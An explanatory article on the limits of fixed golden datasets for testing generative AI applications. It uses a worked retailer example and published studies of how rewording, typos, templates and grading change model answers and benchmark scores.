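# Why fixed golden datasets miss failures in generative AI applications

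## What a golden dataset is and what a passing score is taken to show

A golden dataset is a fixed set of test items that developers use to judge whether a generative AI application works. Each item pairs an input with an approved output or an approved description of a good output. The application is the whole system a user interacts with, including the language model, its instructions, the documents it retrieves, the tools it can call and the conversation history. After changing the application, developers run all the items again and count how many pass.

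These sets are small. In *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, Commey (2026) recommends 50 to 200 cases, few enough to run on every change, and describes the paper's own test suites as "not sized to estimate production reliability". An MIT Sloan Management Review column, *The GenAI App Step You're Skimping On*, suggests a few hundred. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* says 20 to 50 tasks are enough for a team that is just starting, provided they come from real failures. Usage of "golden" varies a little. In *A Practical Guide for Evaluating LLMs and LLM-Reliant Systems*, Google researchers Rudd, Andrews and Tully (2025) call sets annotated by people "golden" and machine-generated sets "silver", though they allow that repeated human correction can turn silver into golden.

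### One test run

An imaginary retailer has a support assistant that answers customers from the company's written policies. The developers have split the policies into 100 passages, or "chunks". Their golden dataset has 200 items, and the assistant receives 50,000 requests a day. One item pairs the input "How do I return a damaged item?" with its expected output, the return terms for damaged goods.

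A script sends that question to the assistant as though a customer had typed it. To find the relevant policy, the assistant first converts the question into an embedding, a long list of numbers computed so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It compares this embedding with those of the 100 chunks, then copies the closest few chunks into the prompt, next to the retailer's standing instructions and the question. Developers call this step retrieval.

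The prompt goes to the language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to calculate the probability of each possible next word or piece of a word. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. This picking, called sampling, usually involves chance, and a setting called temperature controls how much. Less probable words get picked more often at a high temperature, and at 0 the software always picks the most probable one.

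Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains that the same question can produce different answers even at temperature 0. The largest cause, according to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), is that servers process requests from different users together in batches. The size of the batch changes the order in which the machine adds numbers, and because computers round intermediate results, a different order can give a slightly different sum. Some newer models offer no temperature setting. The model marketplace OpenRouter, for example, lists Claude Sonnet 5 as ignoring the parameter.

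The last component is the grader, which decides whether an output passes. It can be an exact comparison, a program that searches for a forbidden web address, a person, or a second language model acting as a judge. A model judge receives the question, the assistant's answer and the approved answer, and is told to decide whether the two answers agree. Commey puts the correlation between such judges and human labels at roughly 0.70 to 0.85 across earlier studies, with large differences between tasks. The approved answer can be a full text or, according to documentation from Langfuse, which makes evaluation software, a list of requirements such as "must mention the refund policy". If the assistant can take actions, the grader can inspect the result. In Anthropic's illustrative refund test, it checks that the ticket is closed and the refund has gone through.

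Product Talk's *Golden Dataset*, a glossary entry for product managers, recommends this procedure for tasks with short inputs and one correct answer, such as sorting a request into a category, and advises against it for long documents or tasks with many good answers.

If 194 of the 200 items pass, the pass rate is 97%. That number depends on the grader as well as the application. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test built from published research computations, and 95% after a researcher repaired the test and gave the model a less restrictive setup. One fault was a grader that rejected 96.12 because the stored answer was 96.124991. The pass rate also depends on chance. An assistant that answers a question correctly 75% of the time will get it right on three consecutive runs only about 42% of the time, so a single pass doesn't show that the assistant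 handles even that item reliably.

### Where the practice comes from

One of the two predecessors of golden datasets is regression testing, in which programmers rerun old tests after changing software. Simon Fraser University's course page *Regression Testing* quotes Fred Brooks's *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), where Brooks wrote that, in theory, programmers should rerun every earlier test case after each fix to make sure that the system "has not been damaged in an obscure way". A variant called golden master testing stores the complete output of an old version and flags any difference in the new version's output. It detects changes but does not check whether the stored output was correct.

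The other ancestor is the labelled test set of machine learning. *AI as a Sport* (Orr and Kang, 2024) traces it to Bell Labs in the early 1960s, when rival groups were building programs to read handwriting, each testing its program on its own data. Highleyman and Kamentsky had 50 people write out the alphabet and the ten digits, producing 1,800 characters that everyone could use. One method, whose inventors had reported 78.4% accuracy, scored 19.6% on the new characters. Bledsoe, one of those inventors, later trained the method on 40 of the writers and tested it on the other ten, which is probably the first documented split between training data and test data. Highleyman considered the collection a poor benchmark and called it "unintended" and "incomplete".

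A regression test shows whether something that used to work has stopped working, and for that purpose only the stored cases matter. A labelled test set is supposed to show how well a system will do on cases nobody has tried yet. That is a much larger claim, and the fall from 78.4% to 19.6% is an early example of how poorly a score on one collection can predict the score on another. Developers use golden datasets for both purposes, often without noticing the switch. The 97% that reassured the retailer's engineers about this morning's change can easily be presented next week as the assistant's accuracy.

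### Who objects to golden datasets

Some of the most direct criticism of golden datasets comes from companies that sell alternatives. In *Beyond Golden Datasets Why Static Evals Miss Critical Failures*, Bhavsar argues that the dataset stays fixed while users and the surrounding systems change. Bhavsar works for Galileo, which sells tools for evaluating live traffic, but still recommends keeping golden datasets as a check before release. In *AI prompt evaluations beyond golden datasets*, an article for the software-testing company QA Wolf, Masters (2025) prefers random samples of production data. A commercial interest does not make either of them wrong, but their articles are evidence only that some people hold this view.

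Groups that don't sell monitoring products have reached similar conclusions. Princeton University researchers, who evaluated 14 leading models in more than 500 benchmark runs, told the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that a growing number of field reports show a gap between benchmark performance and results in deployment. They called their own findings preliminary. *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), a paper on models that invent things about images, describes static test sets as covering a limited range of possible failures, though it also proposes an alternative method. Anthropic strongly recommends automated tests but warns that they can create false confidence when they don't match real usage. In April 2025, OpenAI had to withdraw an update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model, although the update's pre-release tests had mostly looked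 good.

The objection applies mainly to absolute scores. Fixed datasets have a better record for comparing versions. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, reports that rankings of image-recognition models largely held from one dataset to another even though their accuracy figures changed.

### Three inferences from a pass

What a score supports depends on what someone concludes from it. People draw at least three conclusions from a pass, and slide easily from one to the next:

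1. This input passes, so similar inputs pass.
2. These items pass, so traffic passes at the same rate.
3. No failure appeared, so failures are rare.

Traffic means the inputs that users send and how often they send each one. It covers a small part of the input space, which is everything the application could receive, including conversation history, retrieved text and settings. The failure rate is the share of traffic for which the application gives an unacceptable output. If p(x) is the share of traffic that consists of input x, and f(x) is the probability that the application responds to x unacceptably, then the failure rate is the sum of p(x) × f(x) over all x. A run of the retailer's golden dataset tests the application once on each of 200 inputs and gives no information about p(x).

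**Similar inputs.** Inferring from a passed test that similar inputs would also pass is sound if the application treats them the same way. In a conventional program, a developer can often check that. Suppose the retailer's website contains a line of code that accepts a return up to 30 days after delivery, and a test with day 10 passes. Anyone who reads the code can see that day 11 follows the same branch, and two more tests, at days 30 and 31, check the boundary. The code on that branch might still fail for some inputs, for example by miscalculating a date only on 29 February, but the developer knows which inputs the code handles together and where errors are likely.

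A language model has no such branches. A question about damaged goods and a question about gift cards go through the same long series of arithmetic operations, and no line of code corresponds to either subject. For this reason, *Rethinking Testing for LLM Applications* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives little weight to branch and path coverage, the traditional measures of how much of a program's logic the tests exercise. It keeps conventional tests for the ordinary code around the model. The retailer can therefore generalize from one order number to another when testing the code that reads them, but has much less reason to generalize from one question to another when testing the model that writes the answers.

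It is also hard to say which inputs count as similar. Commey compares "How do I return a damaged item?" with "How do I return an item I changed my mind about?". The questions are worded similarly but fall under different policies, so an assistant that gave the damaged-goods terms for both would pass the first item and mislead the second customer. The inference therefore has to be about perturbations, which are small changes to an input that leave the right answer unchanged, such as a typo or a different format. A rewording is a perturbation that changes only the words or the sentence structure. A flip is a change in the output from correct to incorrect, or the reverse, under a perturbation. Researchers have to measure how often flips occur because they can't determine it from the model's code.

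For the pass rate on a golden dataset to hold in traffic, the items have to represent what customers send. The simplest approach is to draw them at random from recent requests and test the version of the assistant that customers are using. Developers seldom build golden datasets this way. Before launch there are no requests to draw from, as Product Talk notes, so developers write the items themselves or have a language model generate them. Real inputs are likely to be much more varied, according to the MIT Sloan Management Review column. After launch, developers add failures that customers have reported. Commey suggests setting a target share for each kind of request, such as 40% order inquiries and 25% returns in an example support application. This helps to the extent that the shares match those in the logs.

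A score can be badly off when the mix of questions in the dataset differs from the mix customers ask. Suppose the retailer wrote two items for each of the 100 chunks, but ten popular chunks account for 80% of requests. The assistant passes 16 of the 20 items on the popular chunks and 178 of the 180 others, for a score of 97%. If it does equally well on real questions about each group of chunks, only about 84% of requests get an acceptable answer, and about 8,100 customers a day get a bad one, compared with the 1,500 expected from the score. A dataset full of deliberately hostile questions may instead make an assistant look worse than its customers find it.

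In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and other statisticians at NIST formally distinguish benchmark accuracy, performance on the fixed questions, from generalized accuracy, performance on all potential questions similar to them. Generalized accuracy is more uncertain because a different selection of questions would have given a different score. NIST's *New Report* summarizes results for 22 models, in which some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

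Generalized accuracy still applies only to questions like those in the set. Coverage is the share of the items on some list, such as the 100 chunks, that the test inputs exercise. A coverage gap is a kind of input that users send but no test input represents. If customers have begun asking about a subject that none of the 200 items touches, no analysis of the 200 results will show how the assistant handles it.

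**The test found no failures, so failures are rare.** This conclusion has the same requirements as the previous one. It also requires a grader that recognizes the failure and enough items to be likely to trigger it. A fault that affects one request in 1,000 would reach about 50 of the retailer's customers every day, but 200 items drawn at random from traffic would miss it about 82% of the time (0.999^200). This calculation doesn't apply to items chosen by hand.

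Selection further weakens the evidence from a run with no failures. Developers adjust an application until it passes its golden dataset, so the result partly reflects their work on those items. Anthropic describes a practice in which tasks with high pass rates "graduate" to a regression suite that should stay close to 100%. Because tasks enter such a suite only after the application passes them at a high rate, a score of 100% is a poor basis for estimating how often customers encounter failures. Fresh data, like the ten writers Bledsoe kept aside, can give a better estimate, but only until developers start adjusting the application to that data too.

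## How rewording an input changes the answer

The retailer's assistant passes the test question "How do I return a damaged item?". A customer with the same problem might type "my kettle came smashed, how do i send it back". The developers can use the test result to expect a correct answer for this customer only if rewording a question without changing its meaning rarely affects whether the assistant answers correctly.

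Researchers have measured the effect of rewording mainly by testing language models on their own with public benchmarks, which are large shared sets of questions with known answers. Like a golden item, each benchmark question has one stored wording and one stored answer. These tests leave out the retailer's retrieval step, instructions and conversation history, so they measure only one component of the assistant.

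### Why two wordings of one question can get different answers

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. Each token has its own row of numbers, which the model receives in place of the text. Developers build the list by counting which sequences of characters often occur together in a large body of text, so a common word usually has its own token, while the same word with a typo is split into several rarer pieces. *perturber* (Tran, 2026) catalogues 68 perturbations, from typos to curly quotation marks, and gives the same basic explanation for all of them, which is that the model receives a different sequence of tokens even though a person sees the same message.

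Computer code allows a clean test of this explanation, because two programs can differ in spacing and still do the same thing. In *TOKDRIFT*, Li, Deng and Nie (2025) applied 24 rules to Java and Python programs, each changing only the spacing or the style of the names. One rule puts a space after a full stop, so ".factorial" becomes ". factorial". The programming language ignores the space, but the tokenizer cuts the original into ".factor" and "ial", and the altered version into "." and " factorial". In one example, a model asked to translate the program into another language failed on the original and succeeded on the altered version.

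Li and colleagues ran nine models on fixing, summarizing and translating code. Among the programs that a rule altered, an average of 9.26% of outputs flipped between correct and incorrect under the naming rules, and 8.29% under the spacing rules. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, the strongest model they tested, flipped on about 6% of altered programs overall and on up to 60% under a single rule. Average accuracy changed much less because flips in opposite directions cancel out. It fell by 2.90 percentage points under the worst rule and rose by 0.32 under the best.

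Several findings by Li and colleagues suggest that tokenization is a cause. When a naming rule changed how the tokenizer split a program's names, one large model flipped on 10.82% of programs, compared with 6.61% when the split stayed the same. Rare spellings also seem to matter. A pair of empty parentheses appears about 144 million times in public Java code, but about 195,000 times with a space inside, and adding that space was among the more damaging changes. Li and colleagues also compared Qwen-32B's internal representations before and after each change. The two versions had almost nothing in common at the input layer but were much more alike in the middle layers, so the model had learned a good deal about which spellings are equivalent. These findings are correlations, and they come from code rather than ordinary language.

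Standard training only improves a model's predictions of the next token. It doesn't penalize the model for answering two wordings of the same question differently. Models still become fairly consistent, because texts with the same meaning tend to continue in similar ways. In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) suggest adding a penalty for inconsistent answers as a possible remedy.

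A small change in the probabilities a model assigns to words can change the whole answer. Suppose the model gives "refund" a probability of 0.41 as the next word and "exchange" 0.40. At temperature 0, the software picks "refund". If rewording the input lowers "refund" to 0.40 and raises "exchange" to 0.41, the software picks "exchange" and the rest of the answer follows from that word.

### Twenty wordings of the same problem

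Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, moved the accuracy of the model LLaMA-2-13B by up to 76 percentage points by changing nothing but the formatting of the prompt. More recent work keeps track of individual questions and of flips in both directions. Thakur, An and colleagues (2026), in *The Wording Effect*, built a system for this called BenchDrift, in which four language models have separate roles:

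1. The generator writes candidate rewordings of a problem.
2. The validator checks whether someone who saw only the rewording would arrive at the same answer, and discards the rewording if not. It should accept "half an hour" for "30 minutes" and reject "72 hours" for "8 days".
3. The target model, the one under test, answers the original and every surviving rewording once, at temperature 0.
4. The judge compares each answer with the stored one, and accepts "12", "twelve" and "a dozen" as the same.

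The rewordings fall into four groups. Linguistic ones change style, such as by making a question more polite. Referential ones change what the text calls things, pragmatic ones change the framing, and structural ones change how the text is organized, sometimes only its layout. One problem describes four books on a shelf and asks for their total thickness, which is 188 mm. Microsoft's model Phi-4 answered the original problem correctly. It was also correct when the problem began "Would you be so kind", when "the second book" became "the next book", and when the shelf became an artwork in a studio. It failed on a structural version that split the problem into a series of smaller questions, replying that it didn't have enough information. The printed excerpt of that version has questions where the original had facts, so the model may not have had all the numbers.

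Thakur and colleagues tested eight open-weight models (models anyone can download) with 7 to 34 billion parameters. They drew 500 problems from each of three benchmarks: GSM8K (school arithmetic word problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) and MATH-Hard (harder mathematics). On average, 20.2 rewordings per problem passed the validator, although a later analysis in the same paper gives roughly 13.

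They call a flip "drift". Let C(q) be 1 if the model answers the original problem q correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and let N be the number of problems. Then:

- Positive drift = (number of problems with C(q) = 0 and at least one rewording answered correctly) / N
- Negative drift = (number of problems with C(q) = 1 and at least one rewording answered incorrectly) / N
- Best case = reported accuracy + positive drift
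- Worst case = reported accuracy − negative drift

The best case counts a problem as solved if the model gets at least one version right, while the worst case counts it only if the model gets the original and every rewording right.

Phi-4's reported accuracy on GSM8K is 93.4%, or 467 of the 500 problems. For 276 of those 467, at least one rewording produced a wrong answer. Phi-4 therefore answered only 191 problems correctly in every wording, a worst case of 38.2%. Of the 33 problems it originally got wrong, it solved 29 in some other wording, for a best case of 99.2%. The gap between the worst and best case averaged 74.7 percentage points across all models and benchmarks.

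Worst-case accuracy is a very strict measure because the model must answer every rewording correctly, and it gets stricter with each rewording added. If each rewording independently made 5% of a model's correct answers wrong, only about 36% of those answers would stay correct across 20 rewordings (0.95^20). A customer sends only one wording, so the average over wordings matters more for estimating the failure rate in traffic.

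In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report average accuracy across wordings. They paraphrased questions from four benchmarks, tested 13 models, and had people check about 1,250 of the paraphrases. Depending on the benchmark, 92–98% of those checked asked exactly the same thing as the original. On GSM8K, Qwen2.5-7B scored 91.0% on the original wordings and 84.8% on average over all wordings. For the same model and benchmark, Thakur and colleagues report in BenchDrift an accuracy of 87.6% and a worst case of 27.6%. The first drop is about six points and the second is 60, partly because one compares accuracy with an average and the other with a worst case, and partly because BenchDrift's rewordings are more drastic. The papers also report different scores for Qwen3-8B on the original GSM8K wordings, 48.0% in BenchDrift and 93.2% in the work by Faghih and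 colleagues, probably because the two teams ran or graded it differently.

All 13 models lost between 3.3 and 6.4 points on GSM8K when Faghih and colleagues averaged over wordings, and even this smaller loss would matter to the retailer. If its assistant's score fell five points from 97%, about 4,000 customers a day would get a bad answer, instead of 1,500. GSM8K consists of arithmetic problems, though, so the loss on questions about returns could differ. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, several models did slightly better on the paraphrases.

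### Why strong models lose more than they gain

Thakur and colleagues found that weak models often gained more correct answers from rewording than they lost, while strong models lost far more than they gained. In all 12 combinations of model and benchmark with reported accuracy above 60%, negative drift was larger than positive drift. Below 60%, the combinations split evenly.

Whether a model loses or gains more correct answers after rewording depends mostly on how many it got right originally, since it can lose only those and gain only the rest. Phi-4 had 467 right answers and 33 wrong ones on GSM8K, so its losses would exceed its gains even if rewording affected both groups equally. Its wrong answers were actually less stable: 88% became right under some rewording, while 59% of its right answers became wrong. On MATH-Hard, the much weaker Mistral-7B got only 9% of the original problems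 right, and every one of those answers became wrong under some rewording. It still gained far more correct answers than it lost because it had so many wrong answers to begin with.

Stronger models' right answers were generally more likely to stay right when the question was reworded. On GSM8K, 41% of Phi-4's right answers stayed right under every rewording, compared with about 6% of Mistral-7B's. The paper concludes that the best models on a benchmark have the scores that depend most on wording, which is roughly true if the change is measured in percentage points.

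Like a strong model on an easy benchmark, an application that passes 97% of its golden dataset has more room to lose points than to gain them when the questions are reworded. The retailer's application passed 194 of the 200 questions and failed six. If the developers reworded all 200, its score could rise by at most three points but could fall much further.

### Which rewordings break the most answers

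BenchDrift applied 32 transformations to problems. Splitting a problem into smaller questions turned 48.9% of the models' originally right answers wrong, and adding extra whitespace turned 11.7% wrong. Rewriting a problem to resemble a computer program, with lines such as "apple_price = 3", turned 41.2% of right answers wrong. It also turned 21.6% of wrong answers right, the highest share for any transformation. The most harmful transformations were largely the same across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.77 between pairs of models, where 1 would mean an identical order.

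When a problem was reworded at about the same length, 19.6% of right answers became wrong. That rose to 28.9% for shorter versions and 34.7% for versions more than twice as long. Since both shorter and longer versions caused more errors, these errors probably did not occur only because some rewordings made a problem simpler or longer.

The probabilities that the model assigned to its own words help somewhat in identifying fragile answers. Rewording broke 38.1% of right answers where the average probability was below 0.85, compared with 18.5% where it was at least 0.95. So even when a model answers a golden item correctly and with high confidence, it may still fail on a reworded version.

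Testing one extra wording per item misses most of the items whose answers can flip. Thakur and colleagues found a flip in 67.2% of problems when they used all their rewordings. One randomly chosen rewording exposed 30% of those problems, five exposed 74% and ten exposed 93%. The retailer would need about 2,000 additional runs to try ten rewordings of each of its 200 items, which is practical before a major release but perhaps not after every small change.

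The size of these effects depends on which models do the rewording and grading. When Thakur and colleagues used other models for those tasks, average negative drift fell from 45.9% to between 34.0% and 36.2%, but the ranking of the tested models by fragility barely changed. No human checked the validator or the judge, so some of the drift may come from bad rewordings or grading errors.

### Typos, padding and paraphrases in commercial models

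The BenchDrift models are all fairly small. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested six open-weight models from the Llama and Qwen families and two commercial models, Claude Opus 4.5 and the August 2025 version of GPT-5. Neither commercial model is still its company's newest. Its main results come from six multiple-choice benchmarks.

The perturbations fall into four types. The table shows how many percentage points four of the models lost between the clean questions and the most damaging perturbation of each type, averaged over the six benchmarks.

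| Type | What changes | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 | Qwen3 32B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word-level | Typos, missing short words, split or merged words, extra spaces | 6.5 | 9.3 | 7.5 | 9.4 |
| Padding | Five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks before and after the text | 1.9 | 0.8 | 5.4 | 21.6 |
| Added context | A persona, an emotional phrase or an explanatory paraphrase | 1.6 | 4.8 | 0.8 | 14.8 |
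| Paraphrase | New vocabulary or sentence structure, written by GPT-4o | 0.4 | 5.7 | 0.5 | 0.0 |

Word-level changes lowered accuracy by a similar amount in every model, including the largest ones. The effects of other types of change varied widely. The paper's headline figure, a loss of about 21%, comes from putting quotation marks around the input to Llama 3.1 8B, which cut its accuracy from 43.5% to 21.9%. The same change lowered GPT-5's accuracy by less than one point. Paraphrases had almost no effect except on GPT-5, which lost between 4.6 and 5.7 points with each of the three kinds. Romanou and colleagues ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, a cheap setting that many automated tests use, so it might have scored higher with more reasoning.

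Writing out its reasoning before answering helped Claude Opus 4.5 only slightly. On the three most damaging word-level changes, it lost an average of 2.79 points without the reasoning and 2.38 points with it.

Questions that no longer made sense are unlikely to explain these losses. Romanou and colleagues had GPT-5 check 2,400 questions altered by the four word-level changes most likely to destroy meaning, and it found five that had lost crucial information. Three experts labelled a smaller sample and agreed with GPT-5's judgments 94% of the time.

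Changing the input affected scores more when models had to write an answer instead of choosing an option. On HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, word-level changes cut Llama 3.3 70B's score from 47.6% to 1.8%. The models often got the logic right but copied the damaged words into their programs, producing lines such as "return numbe r" that a computer can't run. On GSM8K, however, adding context raised the same model's accuracy from 53.8% to 65.6%. A retailer whose assistant copies order numbers or product names into its replies might see a failure similar to the one on HumanEval, which a multiple-choice test would not reveal.

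A single perturbation also changed the ranking of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases, counting any change in order, even two closely matched models trading places. GPT-5 and Claude were not included in this ranking. Padding with line breaks changed the rankings most, while spaces around punctuation had little effect. Rankings were more stable when Kostić and colleagues replaced words in MMLU with synonyms. Their 23 models lost an average of 7.72 points, but the ranking stayed almost the same because most models lost similar amounts.

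### How much of the variation comes from wording

A model's record on a benchmark varies for two reasons: some questions are harder for it than others, and some questions get a right answer in one wording and a wrong one in another. Romanou and colleagues separate the two with a variance decomposition. Let Y be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and the total splits exactly into two parts:

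Var(Y) = variance between items of their average score + average over items of the variance between wordings

They call the second part, divided by the total, the model's brittleness.

Suppose the retailer tests the assistant on four items, A to D, each worded four ways. The assistant gets A right in all four wordings, B in none, and C and D in two each.

| Item | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Wording 4 | Average | Variance between wordings |
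|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

Eight of the 16 answers are right, so the mean score is 0.5. Every score is 0.5 from the mean, so the total variance is 0.5² = 0.25. The item averages are 1, 0, 0.5 and 0.5, and their variance is (0.25 + 0.25 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 0.125. The average variance between wordings of the same item is (0 + 0 + 0.25 + 0.25) / 4 = 0.125. Half of the total variance therefore comes from wording.

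Accuracy is 50% in every column. A developer who ran the dataset once in each wording would get the same score four times and might conclude that wording made no difference, even though the answers to half of the items changed.

In most of the open-weight models, wording accounted for roughly half of the variance. The share was smaller in the two commercial models but still above 25%. Romanou and colleagues ran each version of a question only once, so the wording share includes any random variation between runs, and they treat the figures as upper bounds. More aggressive perturbations would also raise the figures.

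Brittleness is the share of the variance in correctness that comes from rewording. Suppose an assistant always gets 98 items out of 100 right and gets the other two right in half of their wordings. It is correct 99% of the time, yet its brittleness is about 50%, because rewording those two items accounts for about half of the small variance in its results. A very good application and a mediocre one can therefore have the same brittleness score, so the retailer couldn't use that score to estimate how many customers get a bad answer.

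### Why typos cost more average accuracy than paraphrases

Typos break familiar words into unusual tokens and sometimes remove information, so most of the answers that change go from right to wrong. A paraphrase replaces one fluent sentence with another that may suit the model better or worse, so changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right can cancel out in the average score.

Rewording inputs can change many individual answers while barely changing overall accuracy. *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) reports a test of four systems that answer questions about microscope slides of human tissue. Paraphrasing produced no detectable change in accuracy, but 8% to 23% of the answers changed, though some may have gone from one wrong answer to another. Tran describes a similar result for swaps such as "their" for "there". Around 50 answers per model changed, but the net effect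 on accuracy was close to zero for every model tested. Across the models and benchmarks that Faghih and colleagues tested, average accuracy typically moved by 0 to 5%. Yet for up to 23% of questions, the grade on the original wording differed from the most common grade across all the wordings. If the retailer rewords its dataset and again gets 97%, the developers still need to compare the results item by item.

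Romanou and colleagues also used far more typos than most customers would make. By default, their software gave every word a 50% chance of a typo, so a 20-word question would have typos in about ten words. When they varied the number of typos, accuracy fell fairly steadily as the number rose, which suggests that ordinary typos would reduce accuracy less than the table implies. Tran points out that two papers that report results for "typos" may have made different kinds of edits, and he built his catalogue partly to fix this inconsistency.

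Another possible explanation for the small losses in the paraphrase row is that GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases. Romanou and colleagues suggest that it may have made the questions easier by putting them into more standard language, or that models may handle machine-written text particularly well. If so, the losses would be larger when a customer rephrases a question.

Other studies did find large losses from machine-written paraphrases. Navarro Carranza (2025), in *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests*, had two small models from different families paraphrase science questions for each other, and accuracy fell by 6 to 10 points. He admits that some paraphrases added or dropped information, and suggests that the models may have seen the original questions during training, which would give the original wording an unfair advantage. The retailer's private questions probably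 weren't in any training data, but its developers have adjusted the assistant until those exact wordings passed, which could give those wordings a similar advantage.

The kind of paraphrase matters too. Kostić and colleagues had a model replace words with synonyms in one version of MMLU and rearrange the sentences in another. Synonyms lowered scores by an average of 7.72 points, and rearrangement by only 1.64. Some of the synonyms are dubious, though. In a question about the psychologist Abraham Maslow, the correct option "Hierarchy of needs" became "Ladder of necessities". Only the first phrase is the standard name of his theory, so a person who knew the theory well might also hesitate.

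Rewording doesn't always have a measurable effect. In *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), a study of how models set priorities, a language model paraphrased 285 decision problems, and 262 of the paraphrases passed a check by two judges. Four models showed no statistically reliable change in how often they made the choice under study. The paper limits this conclusion to the kind of rewriting it tested. Individual answers could also have changed without affecting the average over the 262 problems.

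## How much of the rewording effect is real

Some of the flips between right and wrong in rewording studies may come from how researchers ran and graded the tests. A grader can reject a right answer because of its format, a model can give different answers to the same input, and a rewording can change the question's meaning. Counting a problem as unstable if the model fails any one of 20 rewordings can also turn a small failure rate per rewording into a large one per problem.

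### How a rigid grader creates flips

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, attribute much of the reported sensitivity to rewording to rigid grading. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, putting each question into 12 templates. A template is the fixed text around a question, including the instructions, option labels and requested answer format. They ran all the models at temperature 0 and compared two ways of grading the answers.

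For multiple-choice questions, the rigid method was log-likelihood scoring. A program gives the model the question and records whichever answer label the model rates most probable as the next piece of text, without having the model write a reply. One template asks for an answer in the form "Option [choice]". A model that followed this instruction would begin with the word "Option", so the labels could all have tiny probabilities at that point, and the program would still pick the largest. In *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification*, Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues (2026) found that these probabilities were often so small that the choice was close to random.

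In the other method, the model wrote a reply, and a second model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, judged whether it matched the correct answer. The two methods gave very different results on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. Under rigid scoring, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 ranged from 25%, the expected score from guessing among four options, to 90%, depending on the template. The standard deviation across templates was 0.28 under rigid scoring and 0.005 under the model judge, where accuracy averaged 90%. With the judge, the average rank correlation between templates for the four open-weight models rose from 0.30 to 0.92, so the templates ranked the models in nearly the same order. Using GPT-4o-mini as the judge gave almost identical results.

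A good rule-based grader can do as well as a model judge. On MATH, a benchmark of mathematics problems, the rule-based grader simplified each expression before comparing it with the stored answer, and the rank correlation was 0.96 with either method. The retailer would see many false flips if it compared each reply with a stored text character by character, and fewer if its grader looked for the required facts.

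Vague prompts also exaggerate sensitivity to rewording. Pecher and colleagues compared minimal prompts, which barely describe the task, with prompts that state it clearly. On multiple-choice questions, accuracy varied by 20–30% across ten minimal prompts but by only 2–3% across ten clear ones. On other tasks, such as sorting news articles by subject, clear instructions didn't always help, but adding two worked examples per category and using models trained to follow instructions removed most of the remaining variation. The models were small, at 3 to 13 billion parameters. Since the retailer's assistant already has detailed instructions, experiments with bare prompts probably overstate how sensitive it is.

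Rigid grading can't explain the flips in BenchDrift, which already used a model judge. It doesn't explain all changes in rankings either. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, the rank correlation for the four open-weight models was only 0.50 even under the model judge. *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (2026) tested how well eleven recent models follow instructions. Changing the form of the instruction reversed the order of 7.4% to 24.1% of model pairs, and under one form Claude Opus 4.8 fell from first to fifth.

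### Stable averages and unstable answers

Hua and colleagues also had three students grade a sample of the replies by hand. The sample covered 50 questions from each benchmark, answered by one model under all 12 templates. This table shows how often the students' majority verdict was the same for every template.

| Benchmark | Model | Same verdict under all 12 templates |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | Gemma-2 | 86% |
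| OpenbookQA | Gemma-2 | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond | Gemma-2 | 52% |
| NarrativeQA | GPT-4.1-mini | 66% |
| MATH | GPT-4.1-mini | 68% |
| SimpleQA | GPT-4.1-mini | 88% |
| All six | | 73% |

For 27% of the questions, at least one template changed whether the answer was right, and this time people did the grading. Hua and colleagues present the other 73% as evidence that templates hardly matter. On ARC-Challenge, Gemma-2's average accuracy barely changed between templates, yet it answered seven of the 50 sampled questions correctly with some templates and incorrectly with others. The high figure for SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions, may be due in large part to questions that the model got wrong every time, since those also count as consistent verdicts.

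Here too, flips in opposite directions can cancel out in the average. Suppose the retailer rewords all 200 items in its golden dataset and gets these results:

| | Reworded item passes | Reworded item fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Original passes** | 189 | 5 | 194 |
| **Original fails** | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| **Total** | 194 | 6 | 200 |

The score is 97% both times, but ten items changed result. Of the six failed items that the developers would have investigated after the first run, five pass in the second, and five other items now fail. This hardly matters if the retailer only wants to estimate its overall failure rate, but it matters a great deal if the developers treat a passed item as proof that the assistant can handle that question.

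Hua and colleagues varied the instructions but not the question, whereas BenchDrift varied the question. The retailer's developers write the instructions and can keep them fixed between releases, but they can't control how 50,000 customers phrase their requests. The stability that Hua and colleagues found should therefore reassure the retailer mainly about edits to the instructions.

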